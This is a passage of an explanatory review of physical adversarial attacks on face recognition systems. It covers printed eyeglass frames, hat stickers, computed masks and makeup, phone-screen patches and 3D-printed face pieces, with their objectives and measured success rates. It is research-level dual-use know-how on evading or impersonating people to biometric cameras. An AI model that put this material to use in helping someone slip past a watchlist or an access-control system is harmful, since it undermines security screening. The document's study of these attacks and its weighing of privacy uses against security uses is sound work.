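As expected, dodging was easier than impersonation, except for the Middle Eastern man. With the standard frames, he failed to dodge the ten-person recogniser in any image. He needed larger frames, covering 10% of the picture, to reach the results in the table. Sharif and colleagues suspected that the recogniser had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person who wore them in its training photographs.

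The impersonation results do not match any obvious resemblance between wearer and target. A man of 41 passed as Milla Jovovich in most images, while a man of 24 rarely passed as Clive Owen. The researchers suggest that some targets are harder for some people to impersonate, but six pairs are too few to show why.

### What a threshold does

Without a threshold, the recogniser always accepts its most probable match, however low the probability. Sharif and colleagues therefore looked for a minimum probability that would keep strangers out without rejecting too many genuine users. For the ten-person recogniser they chose 0.85, which accepted 92.31% of genuine images and no false ones. For the larger one they chose 0.90, which accepted 92.01% of genuine images and 0.4% of false ones. Eliminating the false acceptances would have cut the genuine acceptance rate to 41.42%.

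With the threshold in place, the Malkovich and Daly frames still worked in every image. The Jovovich frames' success rate fell from 87.87% to 48.48%, consistent with 29 and then 16 successes in 33 images. The Owen and Powell frames, which had worked about one time in six, stopped working.

The researchers point out that a success rate of one in six might be enough to fool a system that allows unlimited attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once about 58% of the time. Once the threshold brings the rate to zero, more attempts of the same kind help the attacker little. The Jovovich frames would still get through quickly, so a threshold is a good filter only for weak impersonations.

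### Ten names or one distance

Unlike most systems in use today, the 2016 recognisers were classifiers, which match every face, even a stranger's, to one of the people they were trained to identify. The researchers could therefore test dodging only on those people, because anyone else would have been misidentified even without the glasses.

Such a classifier's probabilities only compare the ten people it was trained to recognize. Suppose the target's output is 6, the wearer's is 4, and the other eight people's are 0. The exponentials are about 403, 55 and eight times 1, so the target's share is 403 out of 466, or 87%. That would pass the 0.85 threshold because the target's output is well above the other nine, even if the face is not close to the target's. An embedding-based system measures that closeness, so looking more like the target than like a few other people does not help an attacker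 much.

Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, tested printed glasses on the public ArcFace recogniser, with full access to its internals. They kept the smoothness term but dealt with the printer differently, by using only shades of grey. The attackers in the photographs were two of the researchers. Without the glasses, their similarity was between 0.65 and 0.70 to their own stored embeddings and below 0.30 to the target.

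The digital glasses raised the similarity to the target to 0.648 on the photographs used to compute the pattern and to 0.451 on other photographs. When someone wore the printed glasses, the similarity was 0.363. So more than two-thirds of the total drop came from moving to new photographs, before the glasses were printed and worn. This measurement is rough, with 14 photographs used to compute the pattern and five to test it, but it suggests why summing over many photographs matters so much.

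The worn glasses also cut the wearer's similarity to their own embedding to 0.305. This made the target a better match than the wearer, which would count as a full success in a closed set. If the system requires a minimum score, the outcome depends on the threshold the operator sets. *City Sentinel*, which accepts ArcFace scores above 0.35, would on average have narrowly accepted the wearer as the target. *Drishti*, which uses a threshold of 0.72, would have rejected the match by a wide margin. Neither would have recognised the wearer as themselves, so the experiment is much better evidence for dodging than for impersonation.

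### The test on a commercial service

In all the 2016 tests in which people wore the frames, Sharif and colleagues knew the recogniser's internal workings. They also tried an attack on Face++, a commercial service that trains a recogniser on photographs its customers upload. They uploaded photographs of the same ten people. For each picture they then submitted, they saw only the three most likely names and a confidence score for each.

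Without gradients, the researchers searched by trial and error. Their program began with 25 frames in random, smooth colours, submitted each one on a photograph of the attacker, and adjusted the whole group towards the colours that scored best. If the target's name was not among the three returned, the program had no score to improve, so it first tried to impersonate someone whose name was returned, since this might bring the target's name into the results.

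The program succeeded on all four pairs of attacker and target in all three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so its limit would not have prevented these attacks. For the easiest pair, the average of 25 queries equals the number of random frames the program started with, so one of those frames seems to have been good enough already. Dodging was easier still, and randomly coloured glasses worked at once on several pictures. The recogniser was choosing among ten people, and these results reflect that at least as much as they reflect the search.

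The researchers restricted the changes to the area of a pair of glasses to keep the attack realistic, but they tested these frames only on digital pictures, not on people wearing them. In a further experiment, also digital, they altered photographs so that a face detector common at the time found no face. This worked on 19 of 20 pictures, and on all 20 after they added accessories such as a wig and a winter hat.

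Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that their test conditions were narrow. They wrote that the room they used, which had no outside windows, might resemble an office entrance, but that a street camera would see the wearer at varying distances and in changing light. They also had not asked anyone whether the frames looked suspicious. They doubted that existing defences would stop the attack, and the 2019 study *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* found that standard defences worked poorly against the frames.

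### Frames that resemble real glasses

The same team took up several of these gaps in a follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2019). Instead of searching for a pattern directly, they trained a neural network to generate patterns. It is hard to write a formula for what makes glasses look normal, and their attempts had mostly failed, so they collected 8,340 usable pictures of real glasses and trained a second network to tell real designs from generated ones. They trained the first network to produce patterns that the second would classify as real and that would also mislead the face recogniser.

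While preparing the recognisers, the researchers added generated frames that were not meant to fool anything to photographs. A 143-person recogniser misidentified the wearer in 26.87% of cases, and a ten-person one did so in 7.81%. The researchers suspected that some people had never worn glasses in the training photographs, and when they added glasses to some of those photographs, both rates fell to 5% or less. The researchers' 2016 recognisers had no such extra training, so some of their failures may have come from unfamiliarity with glasses in general. That would also fit the trouble that the one habitual wearer had in dodging.

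Three of the researchers again wore the frames, now against four recognisers: two that could identify ten people and two that could identify 143. The wearers moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. The team also tested the 2016 method under the same conditions. On average, the new glasses dodged recognition in 97% of video frames and the 2016 glasses in 67%. For impersonation, the averages were about 68% and 31%.

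The 2016 method weakened unevenly when the head moved more. It failed completely in six of the twelve impersonations and three of the twelve dodging attempts, while some of the others worked nearly every time, so hardly any individual results were close to the 31% average.

The 68% average for the new frames also needs correcting, because it leaves out failed attempts. When an impersonation failed, usually because the pattern needed colours too extreme to print, the researchers picked another random target and tried again. They needed more than one target in eight of the twelve cases and used 22 in all. If the ten discarded attempts count as zero, the average falls to about 37%. The comparison with the 2016 method probably favours the new method too, since it covers only targets on which the new method had worked. An attacker could switch targets if passing as any employee of a company were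 enough, but not if they had to impersonate one specific person.

A confidence threshold again made a large difference. In four of the twelve retained impersonations, no video frames passed it. In each of the other eight, more than a fifth of the video frames passed, which would often be enough to open a door that unlocks at the first match. The average across all twelve was about 37%.

In a separate test, wearers kept their heads still while the researchers varied the light from as dim as a corridor to as bright as a shop. The training included a model of how light changes the printed colours, and dodging succeeded in 96% of images and impersonation in 61%. When the researchers left the model out for one wearer, his dodging rate dropped from 88% to 40%. The original 2016 method has no term for light in its objective, and it did badly in informal trials when the light changed.

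The team also asked 301 people online to sort pictures of frames into real designs and computer-generated ones. The participants called 61% of the real designs real, against 45% of the new printed patterns and 34% of the 2016 ones. The best 14% of the new patterns did as well as the better half of the real designs. But the researchers had told participants to look for computer-generated designs, and the pictures showed only flat patterns on a single standard shape, with no face behind them. The study did not examine how a guard would react to a person wearing the glasses.

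Some of the frames worked for people whose photographs were not used to design them. Using patterns computed from 100 people, researchers produced a set of ten pairs, and 92% to 94% of the other people in a 143-person recogniser could avoid being recognised with at least one of them. SC Magazine reported a similar result as five pairs that 90% of "the population" could use, but in the paper that population is the other people in the same recogniser, and the glasses were digital. According to SC Magazine, the researchers advised the US Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, to have people remove glasses and jewellery, which would defeat any such frames.

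### When the attacker does not know the recogniser

A wearer at a real checkpoint will rarely have access to the recogniser's internals, so much depends on whether a pattern designed to fool one recogniser also fools another. In the follow-up study, 44% to 52% of the images that had dodged one design of recogniser also dodged the other, but only 20% to 28% did in the opposite direction. Sharif and colleagues did not report how well impersonation transferred.

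In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested impersonation on embedding-based recognisers with a threshold. They found that beyond a certain point, giving the pattern more freedom made it work less well on other recognisers, because it became too closely fitted to the one used to compute it. To prevent this, they allowed only patterns that a face-generating network could produce, so the frames carried fragments of eyes, brows and skin. The table gives results on 400 pairs of digital photographs for frames computed against ArcFace. For comparison, the last column gives results for cutting the frame-shaped strip out of the target's photograph and pasting it onto the attacker's.

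| Recogniser | Unrestricted pattern | Face-like pattern | Target's own features pasted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (internals known) | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| CosFace | 37% | 58% | 37% |
| FaceNet | 27% | 46% | 30% |
| Face++ | 19% | 34% | 24% |
| Aliyun (commercial) | 7% | 17% | 9% |

When the attacker knew the recogniser's internals, computed patterns succeeded more than twice as often as simple copying. On the other four recognisers, the unrestricted pattern did no better than the pasted strip, while the face-like pattern kept an advantage of 8 to 21 percentage points. When the researchers used a generator trained on pictures of cars instead of faces, the frames still fooled ArcFace 98.5% of the time, but CosFace and FaceNet only about 10% of the time. Apparently, different recognisers respond similarly to face-like features but not to most other patterns, so an adversarial object that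 has to work on an unknown system tends to end up closer to a simple copy.

The test behind these figures was easier for the attacker in one respect, because Xiao and colleagues set the thresholds of the three academic recognisers for the best overall accuracy rather than a low false match rate. They also had one volunteer wear printed frames meant to impersonate three targets. The average similarity to the target ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 on CosFace and from 0.23 to 0.33 on FaceNet. They did not say how many of the volunteer's images would have passed a threshold.

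### From frames to larger patches

The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) says that researchers moved on to larger patches and stickers because frames cover little of the face. Others adapted the printed glasses for near-infrared cameras, though *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) notes that the result is conspicuous in ordinary light. Researchers have also used the terms of the 2016 objective for much more than glasses, and have changed them in ways that reveal more about why the terms work.

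*Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) describes a method that applies the smoothness penalty later than usual, which leaves the search freer at the start. Average success with physical objects was 1.17 times that of the usual method when the attacker knew the recogniser and 1.97 times when the attacker did not. The larger gain in the second case is odd if smoothness matters only because cameras blur fine detail, since both cases involve a camera.

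*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) describes a forehead patch computed using only the similarity scores of an ArcFace model. In digital tests, a grey patch evaded ArcFace in 80.7% of cases and a coloured one in 70.1%. The gap was much wider on FaceNet, which was not used to compute the patches, with 86.4% for grey and 58.2% for colour. This is surprising because a search that allows colour can also choose any grey pattern, so a perfect search would never do worse with colour. Real searches are far from perfect, and restricting them to grey seems to keep them away from patterns that exploit the quirks of one recogniser.

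The grey patch also worked on people. When ten volunteers wore it and walked towards a camera, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The search took at least 10,000 queries, about a hundred times as many as the attack on the ten-person Face++ recogniser. The tasks differ, since one patch had to work for everybody, but the gap gives some idea of how easy the closed set was to fool.

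### A patch on a phone screen

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed the pattern on a smartphone held near the mouth instead of printing it. They aimed only at dodging, and tested the pattern on a commercial face recognition camera whose internals they did not know. They computed each pattern against three public recognisers together, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, so that it could not rely on the peculiarities of any one of them.

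Five volunteers each had five patterns of their own and tried each pattern five times, for 125 trials per method. Because the researchers didn't use a printer, they didn't need a printability term. They argued that they could also drop the smoothness term, and tested the method with and without it. The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 56% of trials with the smoothness term, 48% without it, and 24% to 28% with three older methods.

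The paper presents dropping the smoothness requirement as an advantage, but in its own tests the smoother patterns did better, both on the camera and on the two online recognisers. The difference on the camera is about ten trials in 125, which chance could easily produce, so the safest reading is that dropping the requirement did not help. If smoother patterns really are better, that would fit the results with grey patches and face-like frames, in which a restriction made a pattern more likely to work on an unfamiliar recogniser.

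The comparison with older methods is of limited value because the researchers showed all of them on the phone screen, although at least one was designed for a cloth mask, which covers much more of the face. They report that the camera still identified the person when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, so the attack does not succeed only because the phone covers the mouth. But they give no success rate for those controls.

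A failure rate of about half also matters more for some cameras than for others. The researchers describe the target as a camera that controls access, and someone who dodges such a camera stays outside. Dodging would be useful against a camera that searches for wanted people, but that camera gets many images of each passer-by, and one recognisable image may be enough to identify them. The researchers did not test any proprietary defences, though they informed the camera's manufacturer of their findings.

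*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) observes that physical attacks on face recognition often still require fabrication, equipment or computation specific to one person. Using the phone avoids fabrication, and almost everyone already carries one. The attack still requires computation for each person, because Leonenkova and colleagues made a separate set of patterns from each volunteer's photograph, which took their server between ten minutes and an hour.

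## Hats, stickers, cloth masks and makeup

Researchers have tested everyday objects such as hats, cloth masks and makeup mostly for dodging. Their experiments also help to show how much a computed pattern adds to the effect of covering part of the face, a question the phone-screen tests left open.

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, put a printed sticker on the front of a hat. It hid no more of the face than the plain hat did, so they could separate the effect of the print from the effect of covering the face. They photographed ten people, aged 5 to 36, in the hat with and without the sticker, and compared the pictures using an ArcFace recogniser whose internals they knew. For eight of the ten, the sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's own stored embedding by more than 0.5. The other two were the two children under ten, whose scores in the plain hat were already lower. With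 the sticker, only one person still scored above 0.2.

The computed stickers tended to look like raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko suggest that this is because eyebrows matter a great deal for recognition, and a sticker on a hat can only place them too high. If so, the sticker works by adding a false feature to the face. It worked less well on recognisers not used to compute it, and it weakened as wearers lifted their heads and less of it faced the camera. Each sticker was made for one person, from that person's photographs.

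### One pattern for every wearer

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, looked for a single pattern that would hide anyone who wore it on a face mask. They computed it from 500 photographs of 100 people, none of whom took part in the later tests. Leaving aside a rescaling, they minimised

average of cos( f(R(M, x, θ)), e_x ) + λ · TV(M)

Here M is the pattern, x is a photograph, R is a program that puts the mask on the face in the photograph, f is the recogniser, and e_x is the stored embedding of the person in the photograph. The second term is the same smoothness penalty used for the printed eyeglass frames, weighted by λ.

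Averaging over many faces makes the pattern work for many people, much as summing over many photographs made the printed frames work for one wearer who was moving. At each step, the computer put the current pattern on a random batch of faces and changed it to lower their scores overall.

R accounts for viewpoint. The program estimates each face's three-dimensional shape from the photograph and wraps the flat pattern over the nose and cheeks, so the pattern turns with the head. The program also shifts and rotates the mask slightly and varies the brightness, contrast and noise. θ represents all these changes. Every step is differentiable, so the program can still compute the gradient with respect to the pattern.

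One mask pattern can hide many different wearers because dodging only requires moving each wearer's embedding away from their own record, and many directions will do. Suppose the mask added the same shift to every embedding. In 512 dimensions, that shift would be nearly at right angles to almost everyone's own embedding. If it were 2.5 times as long as the embedding, each wearer's score against their own record would drop to about 1/√(1 + 2.5²), or 0.37. This is only a rough picture, since a real mask shifts different faces differently. The same arithmetic also suggests a weakness, because two wearers would score about 0.86 against each other, and an operator might notice that.

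In digital tests, the shared pattern lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1. Patterns made for individual people lowered it only about 0.1 further. A pattern computed only from women's photographs also worked on men, and vice versa.

Zolfi and colleagues then asked 30 people to walk down a corridor seven times, past a surveillance camera. The camera was connected to the ArcFace recogniser that the researchers had used to compute the pattern. They set the threshold at 0.38, for a false match rate of 1%. Of the frames in which a face was detected, the table gives the share in which the system recognised the person.

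| Worn on the face | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83% |
| Mask with randomly coloured pixels | 54.76% |
| Blue disposable mask | 53.04% |
| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.61% |

The random mask did no better than the blue one, so bright colours alone contributed nothing. Of the 69-point drop between a bare face and the computed fabric mask, about 22 points come from ordinary covering, another 23 or so from printing somebody else's nose and mouth on the mask, and the last 24 from the computed pattern. The computed patterns looked rather like a man's face, so part of their effect is probably the same as that of the printed faces.

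A further test supports this division. The researchers digitally painted a blue mask over the computed mask in the video of people wearing it. Recognition rose from 5.72% to 57.3%, about the same as for people who wore a real blue mask.

However, the share due to covering the face depends on whether the system's stored records include masked pictures. Zolfi and colleagues had added digitally masked pictures to each person's record. In a digital comparison, faces in blue masks scored 0.547 on average against such records, but only 0.399 against records made from bare faces. The second figure is barely above the threshold of 0.38, so a system that stored only bare faces would probably have missed many people in ordinary masks.

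The system declared an identification when it recognised someone in seven out of ten consecutive frames. It identified one of the 30 people when they wore the computed fabric mask, but at least 25 of the 30 in every control mask, including the printed faces that had hidden their wearers in about 70% of frames.

### Computed makeup

In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) tested makeup in everyday colours, partly because security staff can ask people to take off a hat or a mask but seldom ask them to wash their face. For each of 20 participants, they computed which areas of the face most influenced FaceNet's decision, added digital makeup there, and repeated this until FaceNet no longer recognised the person in the picture. A makeup artist then copied the result onto the participant's face. The participants walked past two cameras connected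 to ArcFace, which had not been used to design the makeup.

The system recognised them in 47.57% of frames without makeup, 33.73% with random makeup and 1.22% with the computed makeup. The random makeup was on average slightly more intense (2.85 against 2.64 on a measure of colourfulness), so the computed makeup's greater effect did not come from heavier application. Random makeup produced about 30% of the drop seen with computed makeup, close to the share due to an ordinary mask in the corridor test.

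The effect of random makeup varied widely between people. One woman's recognition rate fell from 34.74% to 4.39%, and neither camera raised an alarm. Another woman's rose from 49.52% to 54.46%. With so much variation among 20 participants, the 14-point average effect is uncertain, but there is little doubt about the much larger effect of the computed makeup.

The control matched the amount of makeup but not its position. The computed makeup went on the parts of the face that matter most for identity, where shading can change the apparent shape of a nose or a cheek. It may have worked more by disguising the face than by exploiting a quirk of one network. That would explain why it transferred so well from FaceNet to ArcFace, and why a design based on a single frontal photograph still worked from two camera angles.

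The cameras also partly explain the 1.22%. The system missed bare-faced participants in more than half of the frames, so many of the frames must have been near the threshold, where a modest drop in score was enough to prevent recognition. When Guetta and colleagues tried random makeup on clear frontal photographs, the recogniser still identified everyone.

### Stickers on the face

Few of these objects have achieved impersonation on a real face. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, sometimes succeeded with FaceAdv, which trains a neural network to design three small stickers for the wearer's face. They knew the recognisers' internals. As in the early tests of printed glasses, each system had to choose from a fixed list of people, here about 150. The table gives their success rates.

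| Recogniser | Dodging, worn | Impersonation, digital | Impersonation, worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 75% | 63.17% | 4.17% |
| CosFace | 100% | 88.67% | 29.17% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 94.50% | 54.17% |

The paper describes 3,300 video frames for each success rate for impersonation with a worn object, but those rates are exact multiples of 1/24. They look like 1, 7 and 13 successes in 24 attempts, which would make them much less precise than they appear. The success rate for dodging ArcFace fell from 87.5% at 30 centimetres to 37.5% at 70 centimetres.

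Guo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful Adversarial Stickers for Face Recognition in Physical World*, used ordinary decorative stickers instead of computing a pattern. They searched only for the position and angle that misled the recogniser, using the names and probabilities it returned. The search took several hundred queries. In digital tests, dodging succeeded on up to 81.78% of photographs and impersonation on up to 51.11%. The video tests, which covered dodging with three people, succeeded in 83% to 98% of frames.

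When the search ignored the curve of the cheek, the same kind of sticker ended up in a slightly wrong place and succeeded in only 33% to 60% of frames. So a roughly placed sticker often worked, and careful placement made it work more often. Kaznacheev and colleagues found something similar when they compared their computed grey forehead patch with a piece of an unrelated person's forehead. The piece of forehead evaded FaceNet more than 64% of the time, and the computed patch 86.4%. On a recogniser that the designer has not studied, a piece of somebody else's face may be nearly as effective as a computed pattern.

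### Stripes and chevrons

A mask pattern has about 20,000 adjustable colour values and needs a printer. *Adversarial Camouflage*, a March 2026 study from the University of Luxembourg, uses designs defined by only a handful of numbers, so that a person can paint them by hand. Each design is a set of stripes or chevrons (V shapes), and the numbers set their colours, angle and width. A computer adjusts these numbers along the gradient to make the painted face less similar to other photographs of the same person.

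Such a small space rules out fine detail, which a brush could not reproduce. It also makes the designs tolerant of mistakes. Slight changes to the colours, angle and width usually changed the recognisers' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The researchers computed patterns on four recognisers and kept those that also worked well on others, to find one design for all faces. They then tested ten recognisers. Seven were convolutional networks, the older type, which build up from small patches of the image, and three were transformers, which can relate distant parts of the face directly. Two of the convolutional networks had been trained on computer-generated faces.

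The researchers first used an image generator to add the patterns to 92 photographs. They then painted patterns on 20 people and took 1,120 pictures in five poses and at two distances. The table gives each recogniser's accuracy at matching photographs of the same person. The last two columns are for the most effective pattern, a set of chevrons.

| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Chevrons, real faces | Chevrons, generated images |
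|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 3.5% |
| SFace (generated faces) | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% | 4.1% |
| IDiff-Face (generated faces) | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% | 36.5% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 31.0% |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 48.7% |
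| EdgeFace (transformer) | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 44.2% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 11.7% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 16.8% |
| Average | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 26.2% |

The computation clearly helped. On real faces, the average error rate was 0.5% without paint, 5.1% with a random pattern and 19.8% with the chevrons. Stripes restricted to certain colours did nearly as well, at 17.2%.

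But the average depends heavily on the weaker recognisers. The two FaceNets and the two networks trained on generated faces averaged 63% with the chevrons, and the other six averaged 92%. The researchers computed the chevrons on TransFace, which lost only about 9 points. The two FaceNets, which they had not used for that pattern, lost 43 and 51. The pattern transferred mainly to recognisers that were easier to mislead. All ten recognisers are public research models, so the results are weak evidence about commercial systems.

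Results on generated images were a poor guide to results on real faces. The researchers write that the simulation overestimated the effect but generally ranked patterns and recognisers correctly. The table shows large exceptions among the recognisers. IResNet100 did worse than all but two of the others on generated images but better than all but one on real faces.

The photographs probably explain part of the gap between this study and the corridor tests. The researchers took all of each person's pictures on one day, in even light, so scores for pictures of the same person started far above the threshold. The paint lowered the typical score noticeably, but often not below the threshold. The same drop might matter more on poor surveillance video or in a search of a very large gallery, where the threshold has to be stricter. Several participants reported that their phones no longer recognised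 them, and the researchers suspect that phones use strict thresholds.

### Dazzle makeup and face detection

The stripes look like an older kind of makeup that had a different target. The American artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a set of bold makeup and hair designs, as a master's thesis at New York University in 2010. Harvey (2011) explains in *CV Dazzle* that the aim was to break machine vision while leaving the wearer visible to people.

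The first designs targeted face detection instead of recognition. Harvey designed one of them to defeat the Viola–Jones detector, which finds faces by comparing the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. The band across the eyes, for example, is usually darker than the cheeks below it. Makeup that reverses enough of these contrasts prevents the detector from finding a face.

Harvey says this worked widely because many systems relied on the same detection profile, so a design that defeated one defeated them all. According to Harvey, this is no longer true of detectors based on neural networks. Harvey made two new designs against neural-network recognition in 2020, but by December 2021 considered the original tactic no longer relevant, according to HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021).

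Results from one kind of makeup therefore do not apply to the other. The corridor studies of masks and makeup counted only frames in which the software had found a face, so they measured recognition, not detection. A dazzle design that hid the face completely would have produced no frames to count.

### Privacy and security

*Face De-Identification* treats wearable objects as a privacy tool because people in public cannot control the cameras or what happens to the pictures. Software that blurs faces after recording requires people to trust whoever holds the original video, while a worn object changes the face before the camera records it. The Luxembourg researchers have people at legal protests in mind, and say their paint can make mass surveillance harder but does not provide complete anonymity.

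The same experiments are also evidence that these objects can threaten security. Guetta and colleagues put their participants on a blacklist and called them attackers, and Shen and colleagues mention an escaped criminal avoiding public cameras. The Luxembourg Army funded *Adversarial Camouflage*, which mentions military uses.

The Luxembourg researchers are not very worried about misuse, because covering the face would usually be simpler and hide more. That is a good argument for a balaclava but a weaker one for an ordinary face mask, which left at least 25 of 30 people identifiable in the corridor. A balaclava also attracts attention, and some places restrict face coverings by law. Computed makeup is most useful to people who need to look ordinary, including both cautious protesters and people on watchlists.

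It is uncertain whether any of these objects looks ordinary. *Face De-Identification* points out that even when a design is meant to be inconspicuous, the claim that it is rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. Zolfi and colleagues expected their mask to go unnoticed because so many people were wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that argument is much weaker now.

Protection can also expire. Harvey said of neural networks that "attacking makes them stronger", since engineers can train the next version on the attack. An operator who keeps the video can search it again with the newer version, so a protester needs makeup that will also work against future recognisers. Someone avoiding a match on a watchlist camera may need it to work only that day.

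Dodging can also harm uninvolved people. *Face De-Identification* defines a properly disguised face as one that matches nobody. In the hat experiment, the wearer almost always scored higher against the closest of 1,000 strangers than against their own record. Those scores may have been too low to pass a threshold, but a search with no threshold could still give investigators the name of someone who was never at the scene.

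## 3D-printed pieces worn over part of the face

Many phones and entry systems check whether a face is real as well as whose it is, so a patterned sticker may fool the recogniser but fail the first check. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, tried to pass both checks with one object. Their method, AT3D (short for "adversarial textured 3D meshes"), uses coloured 3D-printed pieces that cover part of the face, such as the eyes and nose, and are contoured like a real face. Volunteers wearing these pieces passed as other people on two phones and two access control systems, with success rates of 30% to 70% depending on the device.

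### Flat pieces under depth and infrared cameras

An ordinary camera records only colour and brightness, so a nose printed on flat paper can look much like a real nose. A depth camera measures how far away each point is, so it records a flat or gently curved sheet where the nose should stick out. An infrared camera records light that people cannot see. Ink and paper reflect that light differently from skin, so a pattern that blends in under ordinary light may stand out as a patch with a sharp edge.

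Yang and colleagues published example colour, depth and infrared images of a flat piece and a 3D one. The flat piece was obvious in the depth and infrared images, while the 3D piece looked much like the face around it. *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (2025) also reports that depth maps and several other cues that expose photographs and videos have proved inadequate against whole 3D masks.

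An earlier method, Face3DAdv, had already given a worn piece the relief of a face. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, kept the wearer's own shape and computed only the colours. Their program builds a 3D model of the wearer from one photograph, colours an area the size of a pair of glasses, and draws the result from different angles and in different light. It then works hardest on the views in which the pattern does worst. If J_i is the distance between the wearer's embedding and the target's in view i, the program picks that view with probability

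P_i = exp(J_i) / (exp(J_1) + exp(J_2) + … + exp(J_n))

With two views at distances of 1.0 and 0.5, it would pick the harder one 62% of the time. This refinement raised success by at most 2.3 percentage points over picking views evenly.

Five volunteers wore the printed glasses in front of a camera and tried to get the CosFace recogniser to match them to someone else. For comparison, the researchers used the flat, face-like frames that Xiao and colleagues had designed a year earlier.

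| Condition | Flat frames | Face3DAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Nodding | 42.4% | 64.6% |
| Turning the head | 53.5% | 69.4% |
| Changing light | 57.7% | 72.4% |
| Passing a commercial PAD service | 5.1% | 85.5% |

The relief had some effect on recognition and a very large effect on PAD. The researchers attribute the PAD result to the piece hardly changing the depth of the face. That can be only part of the reason, because they sent the service ordinary images, from which it could at most infer depth. The service may also have reacted to the visible edges of the flat frames or to how they reflected light.

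### A face described by 224 numbers

AT3D changes the shape of the piece as well as its colours. It does so with a morphable face model, which describes a face as an average face plus a weighted mixture of typical variations. Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter introduced such models in 1999. To build one, researchers scan many people, line the scans up point by point, and use statistics to find the main ways in which faces differ. The version in AT3D is

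S = S̄ + B_id · α + B_exp · β

T = T̄ + B_tex · τ

S holds the position of every point on the face, and T holds the colour of each point. S̄ and T̄ are the averages. Each column of B_id is one typical difference in shape between people, each column of B_exp is a change of expression, and each column of B_tex is a difference in colouring. The coefficients set how much of each column to add. α has 80 coefficients, β has 64 and τ has 80, for a total of 224.

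Each coefficient moves many points together. If one column pushes the tip of the nose forward by 2 millimetres and widens the jaw by 1, setting its coefficient to 1.5 pushes the nose forward by 3 millimetres and widens the jaw by 1.5. No setting of that coefficient can put a dent in one nostril. Moving the points separately can, but the mesh has 35,709 points, each with three coordinates and three colour values. The search must then adjust about 214,000 numbers, almost a thousand times as many as when it adjusts the coefficients.

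To design a piece, the program estimates the coefficients of the attacker and the target from a photograph of each. It then looks for the α, β and τ that maximise

cos( f(x_adv), f(x_t) ), where x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · R(α, β, τ)

f is the recogniser, x is the attacker's photograph and x_t is the target's. This is the usual formula for pasting a pattern onto a face, except that the pattern is R, a computer rendering of the piece. The program can backpropagate through the rendering to the coefficients, and it adjusts the three groups of coefficients in turn.

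The objective has no terms for smoothness or printable colours, unlike the one used for the printed eyeglass frames. The morphable model partly makes up for this, since a mixture of real faces usually has a smooth surface and skin-like colours. When Yang and colleagues moved the points directly instead, the surface became jagged, with stray points and parts that passed through each other. Adding smoothness penalties to this direct search did not make its pieces work noticeably better on other recognisers.

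They expected the small search to transfer better for the same reason that grey patches and face-like frames had transferred better. A search that can adjust 214,000 numbers can find tiny bumps and specks that happen to affect one recogniser. The small search can adjust only 224, so it always produces something like part of a face.

### Digital tests against flat patterns

Yang and colleagues first tested the method on 400 pairs of digital photographs. The table shows the share of pairs in which a piece over the eyes and nose, designed to fool a recogniser called ResNet50, made the attacker match the target.

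| Recogniser | Flat pattern | 3D piece, points moved freely | 3D piece, morphable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (internals known) | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |
| MobileFace | 96.3% | 85.0% | 96.3% |
| ArcFace | 72.5% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| CosFace | 86.5% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| Commercial service | 43.0% | 71.3% | 88.5% |

On the commercial service, pieces made with the morphable model succeeded twice as often as the flat pattern. Much of that lead probably came from making the piece look like part of a face, which a flat pattern can also do. None of it came from deceiving a depth sensor, because the service compared ordinary pictures. Yang and colleagues compared their pieces with two conventional flat methods but not with the face-like frames by Xiao and colleagues, which had transferred better than conventional patterns. The gap would probably have been smaller against those frames.

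Among the research recognisers, the morphable model did much better than the flat pattern on ArcFace, about as well on MobileFace and worse on CosFace. For a piece over the lower face, it scored 21% on CosFace, compared with 36% for the flat pattern. The thresholds were also lenient, because the researchers set them for overall accuracy, as Xiao and colleagues had.

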